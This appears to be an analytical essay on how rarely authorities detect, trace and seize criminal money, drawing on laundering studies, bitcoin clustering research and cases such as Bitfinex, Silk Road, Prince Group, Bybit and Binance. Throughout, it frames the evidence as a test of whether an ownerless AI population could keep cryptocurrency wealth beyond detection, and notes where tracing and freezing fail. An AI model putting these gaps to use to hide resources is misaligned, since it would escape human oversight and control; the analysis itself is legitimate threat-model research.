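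The banks' motives are harder to judge. A bank that keeps serving a suspicious customer may be careless or greedy, but the law also gives it a reason to file a report and carry on. The Patriot Act of 2001 expanded firms' protection from lawsuits when they file reports. Judge and Kashyap concluded that the leak revealed meaningful deficiencies in the controls of five of the largest global banks.

The leak isn't a sound basis for estimating how often this happens. Its 2,500 documents equal about 0.15% of the 1.7 million reports that American firms filed in 2014 alone, and they weren't chosen at random. Judge and Kashyap warn that leaks are of limited use for assessing the whole system. But the files do establish that banks noticed some very suspicious money and passed it on anyway, so the share of criminal money that states seize can't be the same as the share that someone noticed.

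### Crimes that people decide not to commit

Judge and Kashyap argue that the amount captured can be especially misleading because the controls may also deter some crime. A system that scares criminals off may capture very little, while an ineffective one may capture a large sum because there is so much criminal money.

For example, suppose that two countries would each have €100 billion of criminal income a year without controls. In one, the controls deter nobody, and the courts take 1%, or €1 billion. In the other, the controls deter half of the crime, and the courts take 1% of the remaining €50 billion, or €0.5 billion. Both countries have an interception rate of 1%, but the country that halved its crime has taken less money.

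Europol's analysts saw the same difficulty in their own figures. Many countries were freezing more over time, but the overall trend was down. The analysts thought an increase might come from better enforcement, and a decrease from an established recovery system, payments to victims, or criminals hiding money better.

Ferwerda tried to estimate the costs and benefits of laundering laws. He combined data from the 27 countries then in the EU into an imaginary country of 10 million people. The costs he could estimate came to about €44 million a year, half of it paid by banks and other private firms. The only benefit he could estimate was €474,000 a year in confiscated money, after a reduction for money that courts could have taken without laundering laws by convicting people of the original crimes. These estimates give about €93 of cost for each euro of benefit, close to Pol's ratio of at least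 100 to 1.

But Ferwerda's conclusion was much more cautious than Pol's. He listed five other benefits and marked them all "Unknown": fines on launderers, less laundering, fewer underlying crimes, less damage to the economy and less risk for financial firms. He therefore left open whether the controls are worth their cost. His numbers are also rough. The benefit estimate uses data from only three countries and ranges from about €15,000 to €1 million.

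The size of these benefits is unknown, so it is a mistake to treat them as zero, as Pol more or less did, or to assume that they are large. Judge and Kashyap write that there is "no doubt" that the American system does something to deter crime, but most of their evidence concerns investigators and sanctions officials who find the data useful. That shows that the system helps to catch people, but is only indirect evidence that it deters others. Ferwerda reviewed 25 effects that researchers have attributed to money laundering, including more crime, and found that hardly any have empirical support. He also cites research suggesting that detecting laundering is only weakly related to detecting the underlying crime, if at all.

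Levi also suggests that if criminals couldn't hide and reuse their income, there might be less crime, or the same amount shared among more people because storing large amounts of criminal wealth would be too difficult. In the second case, the largest fortunes would shrink, but the total and the interception rate would stay the same. Levi doesn't claim to have shown that this happens.

### How much of the money criminals still keep

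Defenders of the low percentages have a strong argument that criminals keep most of their money however the figures are corrected. Suppose that Europol's respondents froze €8.1 billion a year, not counting assets still frozen from earlier years, and that all of it was criminal money. Suppose also that only laundered money should count, and that criminals launder 70% of their income, so that €8.1 billion is divided by €77 billion instead of €110 billion. These assumptions all favour the authorities, and the rate is still only about 10.5%.

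I think it's very unlikely that states take more than a small fraction of criminal income, because the estimate of that income would have to be badly wrong. Criminals in the EU would have to earn only about €16 billion a year, roughly a seventh of the figure Europol used, for €8.1 billion to be half of their income. Pietschmann and Walker estimated that traffickers made $26 billion (roughly €19 billion at the time) in gross profit from cocaine alone in West and Central Europe in 2009. That estimate could also be too high, but for the total to be €16 billion, it would have to be far too high, and fraud, theft and other drugs would have to bring in almost nothing.

 

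The reply is much weaker as a claim about detection. Pietschmann and Walker wrote that the main reason for the controls is to let authorities follow money back to crimes and break up the groups behind them. An investigator who uses a bank's report to arrest a drug ring has succeeded by that standard, even if the ring had already spent everything it earned. Authorities can freeze only money that somebody has detected, so the frozen share is a rough minimum for the detected share. In Europol's data this minimum is between 2% and 7%, depending on how the offices counted, and the true share could be much higher.

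The detection rate is probably still far below 100%, because authorities have learned of some very large sums only when somebody told them. In 2009, the US tax authority offered reduced penalties to taxpayers who disclosed secret foreign accounts. More than 100,000 people used this offer and related ones, and paid over $11 billion in tax, interest and penalties. In 2016, a leak of more than 11 million documents from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca, known as the Panama Papers, led to investigations in more than 80 jurisdictions. Governments in 24 of them recovered at least $1.36 billion. Much of this money may have been lawful income hidden from tax authorities, which is harder to spot than a payment from a fraud victim. The Americans may also have come forward because they expected to be caught.

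## The case that cryptocurrency tracing exposes large criminal holdings

Investigators depend less on tips and bank reports when the money is in bitcoin, because they can look up a payment on the public ledger years later. The US government has seized bitcoin worth about $3.6 billion from a 2016 theft, $3.36 billion that a man in Georgia had hidden at home, and about $15 billion that prosecutors attribute to the head of a Cambodian conglomerate. Each is larger than Pietschmann and Walker's figure of $3.1 billion for a year of seizures.

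If investigators can find fortunes like these, they could presumably also find an AI population that kept its wealth in cryptocurrency. But these are the cases investigators solved, and the strength of the argument depends on how often tracing fails.

### From an address to a name

Suppose a drug dealer has 0.3 bitcoin at one address and 0.5 at another, and owes a supplier 0.7. The payment has to draw on both addresses, which requires both private keys. Since people rarely share keys, anyone reading the ledger can infer that one person probably controls both addresses. If the second address later pays jointly with a third, the third probably belongs to the dealer too. Tracing software applies this "co-spend" rule to the whole ledger and groups addresses that seem to have one owner into clusters.

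Harrigan and Fretter (2016), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, studied Bitcoin's first seven years to find out why a simple rule for grouping addresses works so well. They measured how much people reused addresses and how much clusters merged. Reuse helps investigators because each new payment from an address is another chance to link it to others.

The dealer's payment also leaves 0.1 bitcoin over (ignoring the fee), and this change often goes to a new address of the dealer's. An analyst sees 0.7 and 0.1 going out and has to guess which is the change. A wrong guess puts the supplier in the dealer's cluster, along with every address already grouped with the supplier. Enough of these mistakes merge thousands of strangers into one useless group, a problem called cluster collapse. The co-spend rule can also fail when people agree to combine their payments in a single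 transaction, because the software then treats them all as one owner.

A cluster has no name attached, so investigators need information from outside the ledger. Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024), a law firm's account of a court ruling, describes how Reactor, the tracing program sold by the American company Chainalysis, works. Reactor applies the co-spend rule, looks for payment patterns typical of particular services, and takes names from leaked data, court documents and exchanges. Police can order an exchange to hand over the identity file of the customer who used an address. A seized server can be even more useful, because an illegal market's database may list thousands of its addresses.

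Once investigators know who owns one address, they can attribute its whole cluster to that person, including payments made years earlier. One careless payment may therefore expose hundreds of careful ones. But the method only works if the owner has had contact with somebody who knows their identity. If coins arrive at a fresh address and never move again, the ledger shows the amount and date but little else about the new holder.

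### Tests of accuracy

For years there was little independent evidence of how accurate clustering is. Testing it requires addresses whose owners are known with certainty. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) described such data as hard to obtain and warned that wrong clusters could lead to missed or false convictions. One of the few earlier tests used 37,585 wallets whose contents a researcher could see only because of a flaw in the wallet software. Möser and Narayanan still wrote in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) that nobody had rigorously evaluated the techniques in use. They built a test set of transactions where they knew which address had received the change, and used it to develop better rules.

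Police seizures then provided better data. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared Chainalysis's attributions with the records of three illegal services that police had seized, BestMixer, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. The comparison covered addresses, flows of money and the roles of particular addresses. Chainalysis's results were between 24.54% and 94.85% accurate as a lower bound on each service's activity. Fewer than 0.5% were false positives, or wrong attributions to a service.

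The company misses far more addresses than it wrongly attributes. If a market used 10,000 addresses and the company scored at the bottom of the range on a plain count, it would find about 2,450 of them and miss about 7,550, but it would wrongly attribute only a dozen or so addresses to the market. An attribution is therefore strong evidence that money is connected to a service, while the absence of one is weak evidence that it isn't.

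The researchers also found that coverage changed over time and depended heavily on whether the company had identified certain key addresses. When they added a second tracing company, they found it difficult to generalise. Police had already caught all three services, a limitation that no such study can avoid. Services that nobody has seized may well be harder to trace, so tracing companies could be missing even more of their activity.

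### Bitcoin Fog in court

An American court had examined the same software a year earlier, in *United States v. Sterlingov*. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of laundering $400 million and running Bitcoin Fog, a "mixing" service that pooled users' coins to make them hard to trace. The government's experts used Reactor to link more than 900,000 addresses to the service.

Sterlingov's lawyer called Reactor "junk science", according to Fortune (2024). The defence argued that the software had no known error rate and that independent experts had not reviewed it. Accounting Today's *Wall Street-backed crypto tracer under attack ahead of trial* reports that Chainalysis resisted requests for its source code. In a 41-page expert report for the defence, Jonelle Still of the rival tracing company CipherTrace called the attributions "unverifiable" and pointed out that no standards body oversees such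 companies. CipherTrace's owner, Mastercard, later withdrew her testimony.

Judge Randolph Moss allowed the evidence in February 2024. He accepted that Reactor had not been peer-reviewed and that Chainalysis had not compiled an error rate, but he found other support for the software's reliability. An FBI analyst testified that exchanges' records consistently matched the software's attributions. The analyst also traced undercover agents' payments through Bitcoin Fog by hand and confirmed that the software had attributed them correctly. A cooperating defendant had reviewed a set of clustered addresses, 99.9146% of which were correct.

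Most of these checks can reveal only false positives. If police ask an exchange about an address that the software has linked to it, the reply shows whether the link was correct, but nobody asks about addresses the software missed. The 99.9146% figure also rests on one unnamed person who was working with the prosecution. If that rate held for Bitcoin Fog, about 770 of the 900,000 addresses linked to it would be false positives.

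The Dutch test is better evidence because independent researchers ran it on different services. It supports the court testimony of Elizabeth Bisbee of Chainalysis that the software tends to leave addresses out.

The judge also had to deal with the secrecy of some of the rules. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes a passage about confidential details, including the behaviour that would stop Chainalysis from clustering an address. People with that information "could readily adjust their conduct to evade detection". This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it also means that the software works partly because its targets don't know its methods. A capable adversary, human or AI, might learn enough to avoid some detection.

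A jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024. According to *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* (Keely, 2026), an appeals court upheld the conviction on 25 September 2026 and found the forensic evidence linking him to Bitcoin Fog reliable enough.

Tracing can help investigators well before a trial. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When blockchain analytics meet the Daubert test* explains that courts in earlier American cases considered only whether tracing justified a search warrant, which is a different standard from the one for expert testimony at trial. The search can then produce much better evidence, including private keys.

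### The Bitfinex theft

In 2016, a hacker broke into the exchange Bitfinex and sent 119,754 bitcoin to an outside wallet in more than 2,000 transactions. The coins were worth $71 million at the time and $4.5 billion by February 2022, as Tucker (2022) reported for the Associated Press. Bitfinex knew what it had lost, so the money was known to be criminal almost from the start, but identifying the thief took much longer.

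According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Arrested for Alleged Conspiracy to Launder $4.5 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency*, about 25,000 of the coins left the wallet over the next five years and passed through exchanges, illegal markets, accounts in false names and other cryptocurrencies. Some of the money reached financial accounts controlled by Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan, a married couple in New York. The other 94,000 or so stayed in the wallet.

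The Department did not say which clue first led agents to the couple. It was probably one of those accounts, because the 94,000 coins that never moved could not have identified anyone. If so, spending a fifth of the hoard led agents to the rest.

The agents still needed the keys to the wallet. They obtained warrants for the couple's online accounts and found the keys in files in one of Lichtenstein's. They seized the remaining coins, worth $3.6 billion, and arrested the couple on 8 February 2022, more than five years after the theft. Both pleaded guilty in 2023, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced Lichtenstein to five years in prison and Morgan to 18 months.

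### James Zhong and Silk Road

In September 2012, James Zhong exploited a fault in the withdrawal system of Silk Road, an online market for drugs and other illegal goods, and took about 50,000 bitcoin. Within days he had gathered them into two large sums, and he kept his coins for nine years. *Historic $3.36 billion cryptocurrency seizure and conviction in connection with Silk Road* (2022), an announcement by the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, describes the theft.

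In 2017, Bitcoin split into two currencies, and everyone who held bitcoin received an equal number of coins in the new one. Zhong swapped his 50,000 new coins for about 3,500 more bitcoin at an overseas exchange that might have known who he was. Agents did not search his house until four years later.

Investigators searched Zhong's house in November 2021 and found the devices that held his bitcoin in a floor safe and in a popcorn tin in a bathroom closet. The devices held 50,491 of the roughly 53,500 bitcoin he had made from the theft, or about 94%. He later handed over about 1,000 more voluntarily. The IRS's *Silk Road dark web fraud defendant sentenced following seizure and forfeiture* (2023) reports that he was sentenced to a year and a day in prison and that the government obtained final forfeiture orders.

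The prosecutor, Damian Williams, credited "state-of-the-art cryptocurrency tracing and good old-fashioned police work". His office did not name the first clue, so it is unclear how much each contributed. But nearly all the payments in the announcement were on public ledgers by the end of 2017. If those ledgers alone had been enough, agents could probably have come sooner. They may have had to wait for better software or for information from outside the ledgers.

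### The Prince Group bitcoin

The largest seizure was of 127,271 bitcoin, worth about $15 billion. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with running forced-labour compounds whose workers defrauded people around the world. The US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced-Labor Scam Compounds* also announced a civil forfeiture case against the bitcoin, which was already in American custody. Prosecutors alleged that Chen had personally held the keys, but did not explain how the government had acquired control of the coins.

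A reported theft might explain the American seizure. According to VnExpress' *Bí ẩn 127.000 Bitcoin giữa ông trùm Chen Zhi và chính phủ*, a Vietnamese news article, hackers emptied the wallets of LuBian, Prince Group's bitcoin-mining business, in about two hours on 29 December 2020. They took 127,272 bitcoin, then worth $3.5 billion, which is almost exactly the amount the United States seized. Chen and his company wrote about 1,500 messages on blockchains offering the thief a reward, but got no reply.

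A weaker source, the Indonesian article *AS Mencuri Bitcoin Senilai $15 Miliar dari Raja Penipuan Tiongkok* on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, reports that the stolen coins did not move for almost four years, until mid-2024. The analytics company Arkham has labelled the wallets where the coins ended up as belonging to the US government.

In November 2025, China's national computer-virus centre accused the United States of carrying out the theft itself. It argued in part that an ordinary thief would not leave the coins alone for so long, but this is weak evidence, since the Bitfinex thief left almost four fifths of his coins untouched for more than five years. Others have suggested that a hacker took the coins and later gave them to the American authorities. Both accounts fit the public ledger, which shows that the coins moved but not who held the keys.

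On 10 March 2026, Chen's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the forfeiture case and to make the government explain how it got the coins. *Prince Group and Chen Zhi's $15 Billion Bitcoin Seizure Under Fire*, by MDF Law, a firm that represents victims, summarises the lawyers' complaints as misidentified images, unexplained evidence and gaps in the timeline. Prosecutors replied that Chen has no standing in the case, and a spokesperson declined to comment on how the government obtained the bitcoin.

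Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China, out of American reach. Cioffi (2026), in *Byteing Back*, writes that this does not stop the American case, because the case concerns the property. Dozens of parties now claim the coins, and no ruling on who owns them has been reported.

It's also unclear what first led American investigators to Chen. Cioffi says the FBI traced laundering to accounts and shell companies connected to Brooklyn, where prosecutors say a local network had handled money from more than 250 victims, so investigators may have started with those payments. The FBI's Christopher Raia said the operation had "evaded law enforcement detection for years". Technology may have had little to do with that, since The Bureau's *How a $15 Billion Fujian Scam Empire That Preyed on Americans* reports the American allegation that Prince Group paid Chinese security officials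 for warnings of police raids.

### What the three fortunes have in common

Most of the value of these seizures came from a rise in bitcoin's price. Zhong's coins were worth roughly $12 each when he took them. The Bitfinex row covers only the coins agents recovered.

| Holding | Value when stolen | Value when the US seized it or announced the seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Bitfinex, about 94,000 coins | $56 million | $3.6 billion |
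| Zhong, about 50,000 coins | $0.6 million | $3.36 billion |
| Prince Group, 127,271 coins | $3.5 billion | $15 billion |

This makes the dollar value of seizures a poor guide to the interception rate. In the Bitfinex case, dividing the $3.6 billion seized by the $71 million stolen gives a rate of more than 5,000%, but police seized about 79% of the coins. That is still far higher than Europol's 1% for criminal profits as a whole.

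In each case, somebody had also lost the money and could have pointed to where it went. Bitfinex knew which coins had been stolen from it, Silk Road's bitcoin was widely known to be missing, and prosecutors say Prince Group had thousands of victims. An AI population that stole or defrauded people would leave investigators the same kind of starting point. If it earned its coins by selling ordinary services, no victim would report an address to trace from, and investigators would have to notice the earnings another way.

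The successes are also concentrated in a few cases. The Block's *UK High Court rules Chinese law governs claims over $5 billion* (2026) puts US government holdings at an estimated 328,372 bitcoin in October 2026, and the Prince Group coins alone would be 39% of that. Britain's estimated 61,245 bitcoin come almost entirely from one Chinese investment fraud. So a few discoveries can produce large totals even if most criminal holdings stay hidden. Agents also got the keys through searches in the Bitfinex and Zhong cases, whereas some thieves have kept coins that anyone can trace.

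### Yearly totals from the tracing companies

Tracing companies try to count all the criminal money they can see, which might be a better guide than a few famous cases. Chainalysis estimated that criminal addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the volume of cryptocurrency transactions. TRM Labs estimated $158 billion, or 1.2%. The amounts are close, but together with the percentages they imply a total volume of more than $15.4 trillion for Chainalysis and about $13.2 trillion for TRM. The percentages therefore depend on how each company counts ordinary payments as well as criminal ones.

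Both companies sell tracing, so neither is neutral. A large total helps them advertise the need for their products, but the exchanges that buy those products would probably prefer a small one. For example, *Tracing firms say Binance's clean-up claims left out key crime stats*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports that the exchange Binance cited Chainalysis data to claim that it had cut its "direct exposure to illicit flows" by at least 96% since early 2023. Money counts as direct exposure only if it comes straight from an address that a tracing company has identified as criminal, so sending it through another address first can be enough to keep it out of the statistic.

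Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) describes its totals as lower bounds because they cover only the criminal addresses that the company has identified so far. They leave out any hoard at an unidentified address. They also count only money arriving during the year, so the Bitfinex coins, though known to be stolen, would have added nothing in years when they did not move.

The tracing companies' figure of "under 1%" therefore doesn't mean that crime makes up a smaller share of cryptocurrency activity than of the ordinary economy, where Pietschmann and Walker put criminal proceeds at 3.6% of GDP. Their estimate tries to include undetected crime. The tracing companies leave undetected crime out of their criminal totals, but may still include its payments in the total volume as legitimate transactions.

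The totals also can't show, even roughly, what share of criminal money goes undetected. Chainalysis first reported $24.2 billion for 2023, then revised that figure to $46.1 billion a year later. Those figures are consistent with a true total of $50 billion, in which case the company had found 48% at first and 92% a year later. They are also consistent with a true total of $500 billion, in which case it had found 5% and then 9%.

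The agreement between Chainalysis and TRM doesn't settle it either. Two lists can sometimes reveal what both have missed, a method that biologists use to count animals:

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{\text{first list} \times \text{second list}}{\text{amount on both lists}}$$

If $150 billion appeared on both companies' lists for 2025, the estimated total would be about $162 billion, so the companies would have missed very little. If only $80 billion did, it would be about $304 billion. The companies' published totals would be the same in both cases. The method also works only if the lists are independent, but tracing companies use similar rules and learn from the same court cases. They would tend to find and miss the same criminals, which would make the estimate too low.

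The revisions do show that detection is delayed. Chainalysis's first total for 2023 was only 52% of the total it reported a year later. The company also raised its first estimate for 2024, which was over $40.9 billion. *A Survey of Transaction Tracing Techniques for Blockchain Systems* (2025) repeats that first estimate as money that victims lost, but it is the amount that criminal addresses received.

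According to Chainalysis, much of the 2023 increase came from organisations that supplied laundering and other services to criminals, such as vendors operating through Huione. When Chainalysis classifies a vendor as criminal, it can add years of the vendor's past income at once, and some of that income may have come from honest customers. Part of the increase may therefore not be late detection in the ordinary sense. But Chainalysis could classify a vendor as criminal only after learning what it did, so the revision still measures a real lag between a payment and its recognition as criminal.

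If the 2025 total were revised upward by the same proportion as the 2023 total, it would rise from $154 billion to about $293 billion. This is not a reliable forecast, because the 2023 revision may have been unusually large, but it suggests how much criminal money can pass through a public ledger and look ordinary for a year or more. Payments that escape notice at first may still be identified later, because they remain on the ledger.

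## Whether money that has been traced can still be moved and spent

Agents needed the keys to seize the Bitfinex coins, even after tracing them. Criminals might therefore keep nearly all their money even if tracing works. An ownerless AI population might also survive being noticed if nobody could block its money.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges. Most of it was in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. According to Gulf News' *Bybit sues North Korea and Lazarus Group over $1.5 billion crypto hack*, the hackers had broken into one of Bybit's suppliers and changed the destination of a transfer, so Bybit itself sent them the coins. Five days later, the FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korean hackers it calls TraderTraitor and asked exchanges and similar businesses to block payments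 from the hackers' addresses. By then the hackers had swapped some of the money for bitcoin and other currencies and spread it over thousands of addresses. North Korea has denied responsibility for thefts of this kind.

Investigators could hardly have hoped for a better start, since they knew the amount, the date and, within a week, the likely culprit. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, published running totals of what had become of the money, which he valued at $1.4 billion:

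| Date | Still traceable | Lost from view | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2025 | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March 2025 | 88.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| 21 April 2025 | 68.6% | 27.6% | 3.8% |

On 20 March, about 25 times as much of the stolen money was traceable as was frozen. Digital Money Box's *Bybit*, a reposted news story, reports that the hackers had by then turned 86% of what they stole into 12,836 bitcoin in 9,117 wallets. It also says that they laundered everything in ten days. Since almost 89% was still traceable, this probably means that they had changed the currency and scattered the coins but had not yet hidden most of them.

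The share of the money that analysts could no longer trace fell by more than half during March, perhaps because they picked up some trails again or corrected earlier mistakes. It then rose to more than a quarter in April. Zhou explained in a post reproduced by ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, that most of the untraceable money had gone through mixers and then to dealers who trade outside the exchanges. The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* cites an undated count on Bybit's bounty website, probably from later, that puts the untraceable share above 60%, or more than $868 million.

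In its latest figures, published on 8 August 2026, Bybit (2026) reported that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that more than 28 exchanges and custodians (firms that hold coins for clients) had frozen another $30.5 million. Together that is about $79 million, or 5–6% of the loss. Zhou's 3.8% in April 2025 was already worth about $54 million, so Bybit and its allies caught about two thirds of the total in the first two months and the rest over the next almost sixteen.

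All these figures come from the victim, which had reasons to sound hopeful, and the later figures are no more flattering than the earlier ones. They also don't measure how much the hackers turned into ordinary money. Some of the coins that analysts lost track of may still be unspent, and analysts may find them again. But the hackers have kept control of roughly 95% of the money, even though the FBI attributed the theft within five days.

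### Laundering networks that keep working

North Korea's hackers have a state's protection, so the Bybit case may not show what ordinary criminals can do. More broadly, Chainalysis estimated that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime*, 2026), up from $10 billion in 2020 (Insurance Journal, 2026).

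Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of the 2025 total, about a fifth. Their clients hand over criminal cryptocurrency and get back money that is easier to spend. The networks need customers, so they can't be very secret. The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* reports that they advertise in groups on the messaging app Telegram and rely on marketplaces that protect both sides of a deal from being cheated. Chainalysis identified nearly 1,800 active wallets behind the $16.1 billion, or about $9 million per wallet.

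Chainalysis counts only criminal addresses that it has identified, so all of the $82 billion was visible to it at some point, and the launderers still moved the money.

The weak point in this argument is the phrase "at some point", because Chainalysis can recognise an address long after money has passed through it, as its revised total for 2023 showed. If it recognised a wallet in December 2025, the owner may already have moved most of the year's money through it, and no exchange could have known to refuse that money. Analysts probably identified part of the $82 billion only after it had moved.

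It is also uncertain how much money the Chinese-language networks launder. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets* cites both Chainalysis's figure of $16 billion and a TRM Labs figure of more than $100 billion, over six times as much. The companies probably define a "network" differently, and one of them may count the same money each time it changes hands. The disagreement casts little doubt on whether the networks still operate.

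### The rouble token A7A5

The clearest case of money that moves despite being seen is A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the rouble. Detecting it takes almost no work, because its payments appear on public ledgers and the chairman of PSB, a Russian state bank, gives interviews about the volume. The token serves A7, a payments platform that PSB set up in late 2024 so that Russian firms could pay and receive money abroad after sanctions cut them off from normal banking. *Russia-Linked A7A5 Handled $140bn in Stablecoin Payments* (2026) reports that PSB owns 49% of A7 and that Ilan Shor, a Moldovan businessman under American and EU sanctions, owns the rest.

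The United States sanctioned the system, including its Kyrgyz issuer, Old Vector, in August 2025. The EU banned all transactions related to the token that October, and Britain extended its own sanctions to the wider A7 network in May 2026. The Polish foreign-policy institute PISM gives these dates in its paper *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia*.

People still use A7A5, but it isn't clear how much the sanctions have hurt it. In January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Russia-Linked Stablecoin’s Transactions Top $100 Billion in Year* (2026) reported that transactions had totaled more than $100 billion in under a year, according to the tracing company Elliptic. By then, daily volume had fallen from a peak above $1.5 billion to about $500 million. In August 2026, PSB's chairman claimed a total of nearly $140 billion. If both totals are right and count the same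 thing, users moved about $40 billion in the 201 days between the two reports, or about $200 million a day, down from an average of just under $300 million a day before January.

DIA, a data vendor, also cites Elliptic but gives a much higher figure of about $1 billion a day for August 2026. At that rate, users would have added about $200 billion since January, five times what the bank claimed. The daily figure may be out of date, or the bank may leave out some transfers. Either way, a year of sanctions has not stopped the token, though its use has slowed according to the bank's figures.

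A7A5 is a better example of payment than of hoarding. The tokens in existence were worth only about $470 million in August 2026, so the $140 billion means that each token changed hands about 300 times on average. Users seem to hold it only long enough to send a payment across a border. It also pays for trade that is illegal mainly because of sanctions, which is different from spending money stolen from a victim. Its users still need dollars, and *The Shadow Crypto Economy Feeding Russia's War Machine*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes dollar stablecoins such as Tether's as indispensable to Russia's cross-border payments, despite the effort to build a separate system.

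### The Binance theft and the power to freeze

Dollar stablecoins, unlike bitcoin, have issuers that can often freeze a balance without the holder's key, and some issuers can also move the tokens without the holder's agreement. Chainalysis estimated that stablecoins made up 84% of criminal cryptocurrency volume in 2025, or about $129 billion of its $154 billion total. On the face of it, issuers could have frozen most of the criminal money on public ledgers.

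The largest test came on 29 October 2026, when hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest exchange. The FBI again blamed TraderTraitor. Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea’s Binance Hack* reports that the two biggest stablecoin issuers, Tether and Circle, froze $2.7 billion in the immediate aftermath. In a Justice Department statement reproduced in Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*, a Secret Service official said that his investigators had identified and frozen funds "within minutes of the hack". The agency was praising its own work, but the amounts support the claim that somebody acted very fast. The thieves also moved quickly, and Elliptic counted more than 20,000 wallets and at least 65,000 transactions in the first week.

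Freezing was only the beginning of the legal process, and much less money has passed the later stages:

| Binance theft | Amount | Share of $6.3bn |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, seized or returned by 23 November | over $2.9bn | 46% |
| Covered by American court orders by 12 November | over $1.2bn | 19% |
| In the American forfeiture claim of 23 November | over $1.1bn | 17% |
| Returned to Binance by early December | $27.8m | 0.4% |

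The American government requested the order that restrained the $1.1 billion, all in Circle's stablecoin, USDC, and then filed to take ownership of it, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026) attributes the freezing of the wider $2.7 billion to American authorities and private companies. Some of that money was not covered by an American court order, and the issuers may have frozen it on their own initiative or because police or Binance asked them to. Binance also obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion from a court in Abu Dhabi, where its main regulator is based.

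Binance recovered the $27.8 million differently. BitGo, which issues a smaller stablecoin called USD1, moved the frozen tokens from the hackers' wallet to Binance's recovery account, according to Jeong in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*. The hackers still had the key to that wallet but could not stop the transfer.

The 46% is the right figure for judging whether thieves can spend traced money. Stone (2026) points out in *US Moves to Take $1.1B in Frozen USDC From Binance Hackers* that a thief can't spend frozen tokens even if the victim waits years to get them back. No court had ruled on the forfeiture claim by 24 November. Binance had meanwhile covered the loss from its own funds, according to The Block's *DOJ moves to seize $1.2 billion from Binance hack* (2026).

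The remaining 54% is about $3.4 billion, more than twice the entire Bybit theft, and the hackers were still laundering it in mid-November. Thieves can keep more money from a very large theft, even if a high share of it is frozen, than from a smaller theft with little frozen.

The share of criminal money that somebody could have frozen in time is also probably lower than 84%. A7A5 is a stablecoin too, and its first-year volume of about $100 billion could account for most of the $129 billion in criminal stablecoin volume if Chainalysis counted those transfers as criminal, which seems likely given the sanctions. Old Vector can presumably block an address, but it has little reason to help the governments that sanctioned it. If nearly all of A7A5's volume is in the $129 billion, only about $30 billion was in tokens whose issuers might cooperate.

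### Why some criminals lose traced money and others keep it

The FBI attributes the Bybit and Binance thefts, twenty months apart, to the same group. About 5% of the Bybit money was frozen or recovered, compared with 46% of the Binance money. The most obvious difference is the cryptocurrencies involved. The hackers took mostly ether from Bybit and soon held most of the proceeds in bitcoin, and neither currency has an issuer that could freeze it. In the Binance case, at least $1.1 billion passed through a single American company's stablecoin. But Binance is also larger, and the agencies and issuers had learned from Bybit, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the issuers alone.

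A smaller theft suggests that the power to freeze matters more than the type of coin. In April 2026, hackers took roughly $292 million from a service called KelpDAO. Some of the money was on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, whose security council can intervene in emergencies. *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million After Hack by Lazarus Group* (Miller, 2026), a brief article on an investment site, reports that the council froze $70 million, about 24% of the loss. So even coins without an issuer can sometimes be frozen, depending on the network that carries them.

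Speed matters mainly where somebody can freeze the coins. The official warnings about the two large thefts came about equally quickly. The FBI published its notice on Bybit on the fifth day, and the agencies' alert about Binance came in the week before 12 November, within about ten days. Public warnings therefore cannot explain why the results differed so much, but a freeze in the first minutes might. Bybit had to catch coins as they arrived at exchanges. ForkLog reported that Zhou said on 4 March 2025 that the next weeks would be critical, because the hackers would start to clean the coins there. Bybit's allies added only a small amount after April, which supports his view.

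After the Bybit theft, German authorities took down eXch, an exchange that had handled some of the stolen money, and later worked with Swiss authorities to disrupt the mixing service Cryptomixer. This may make it harder to launder money from the next theft, but it came too late to stop the hackers from using those services on Bybit's coins.

Courts can help only when someone obeys their orders. In August 2026, an American court barred the unnamed holders of identified Bybit coins from moving them. An exchange that wants to keep its licence will comply, but a hacker in Pyongyang can ignore the order. A claimant with a court's backing can also ask the issuer to block tokens. *Newton AC/DC Fund L.P. v. Hector DAO*, an opinion by Judge Kirsch in New Jersey, describes an investment fund that wanted Circle, which was not a party to the case, to block the tokens in a particular wallet. This works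 only if the court can reach the issuer, so A7A5's users have little to fear from it.

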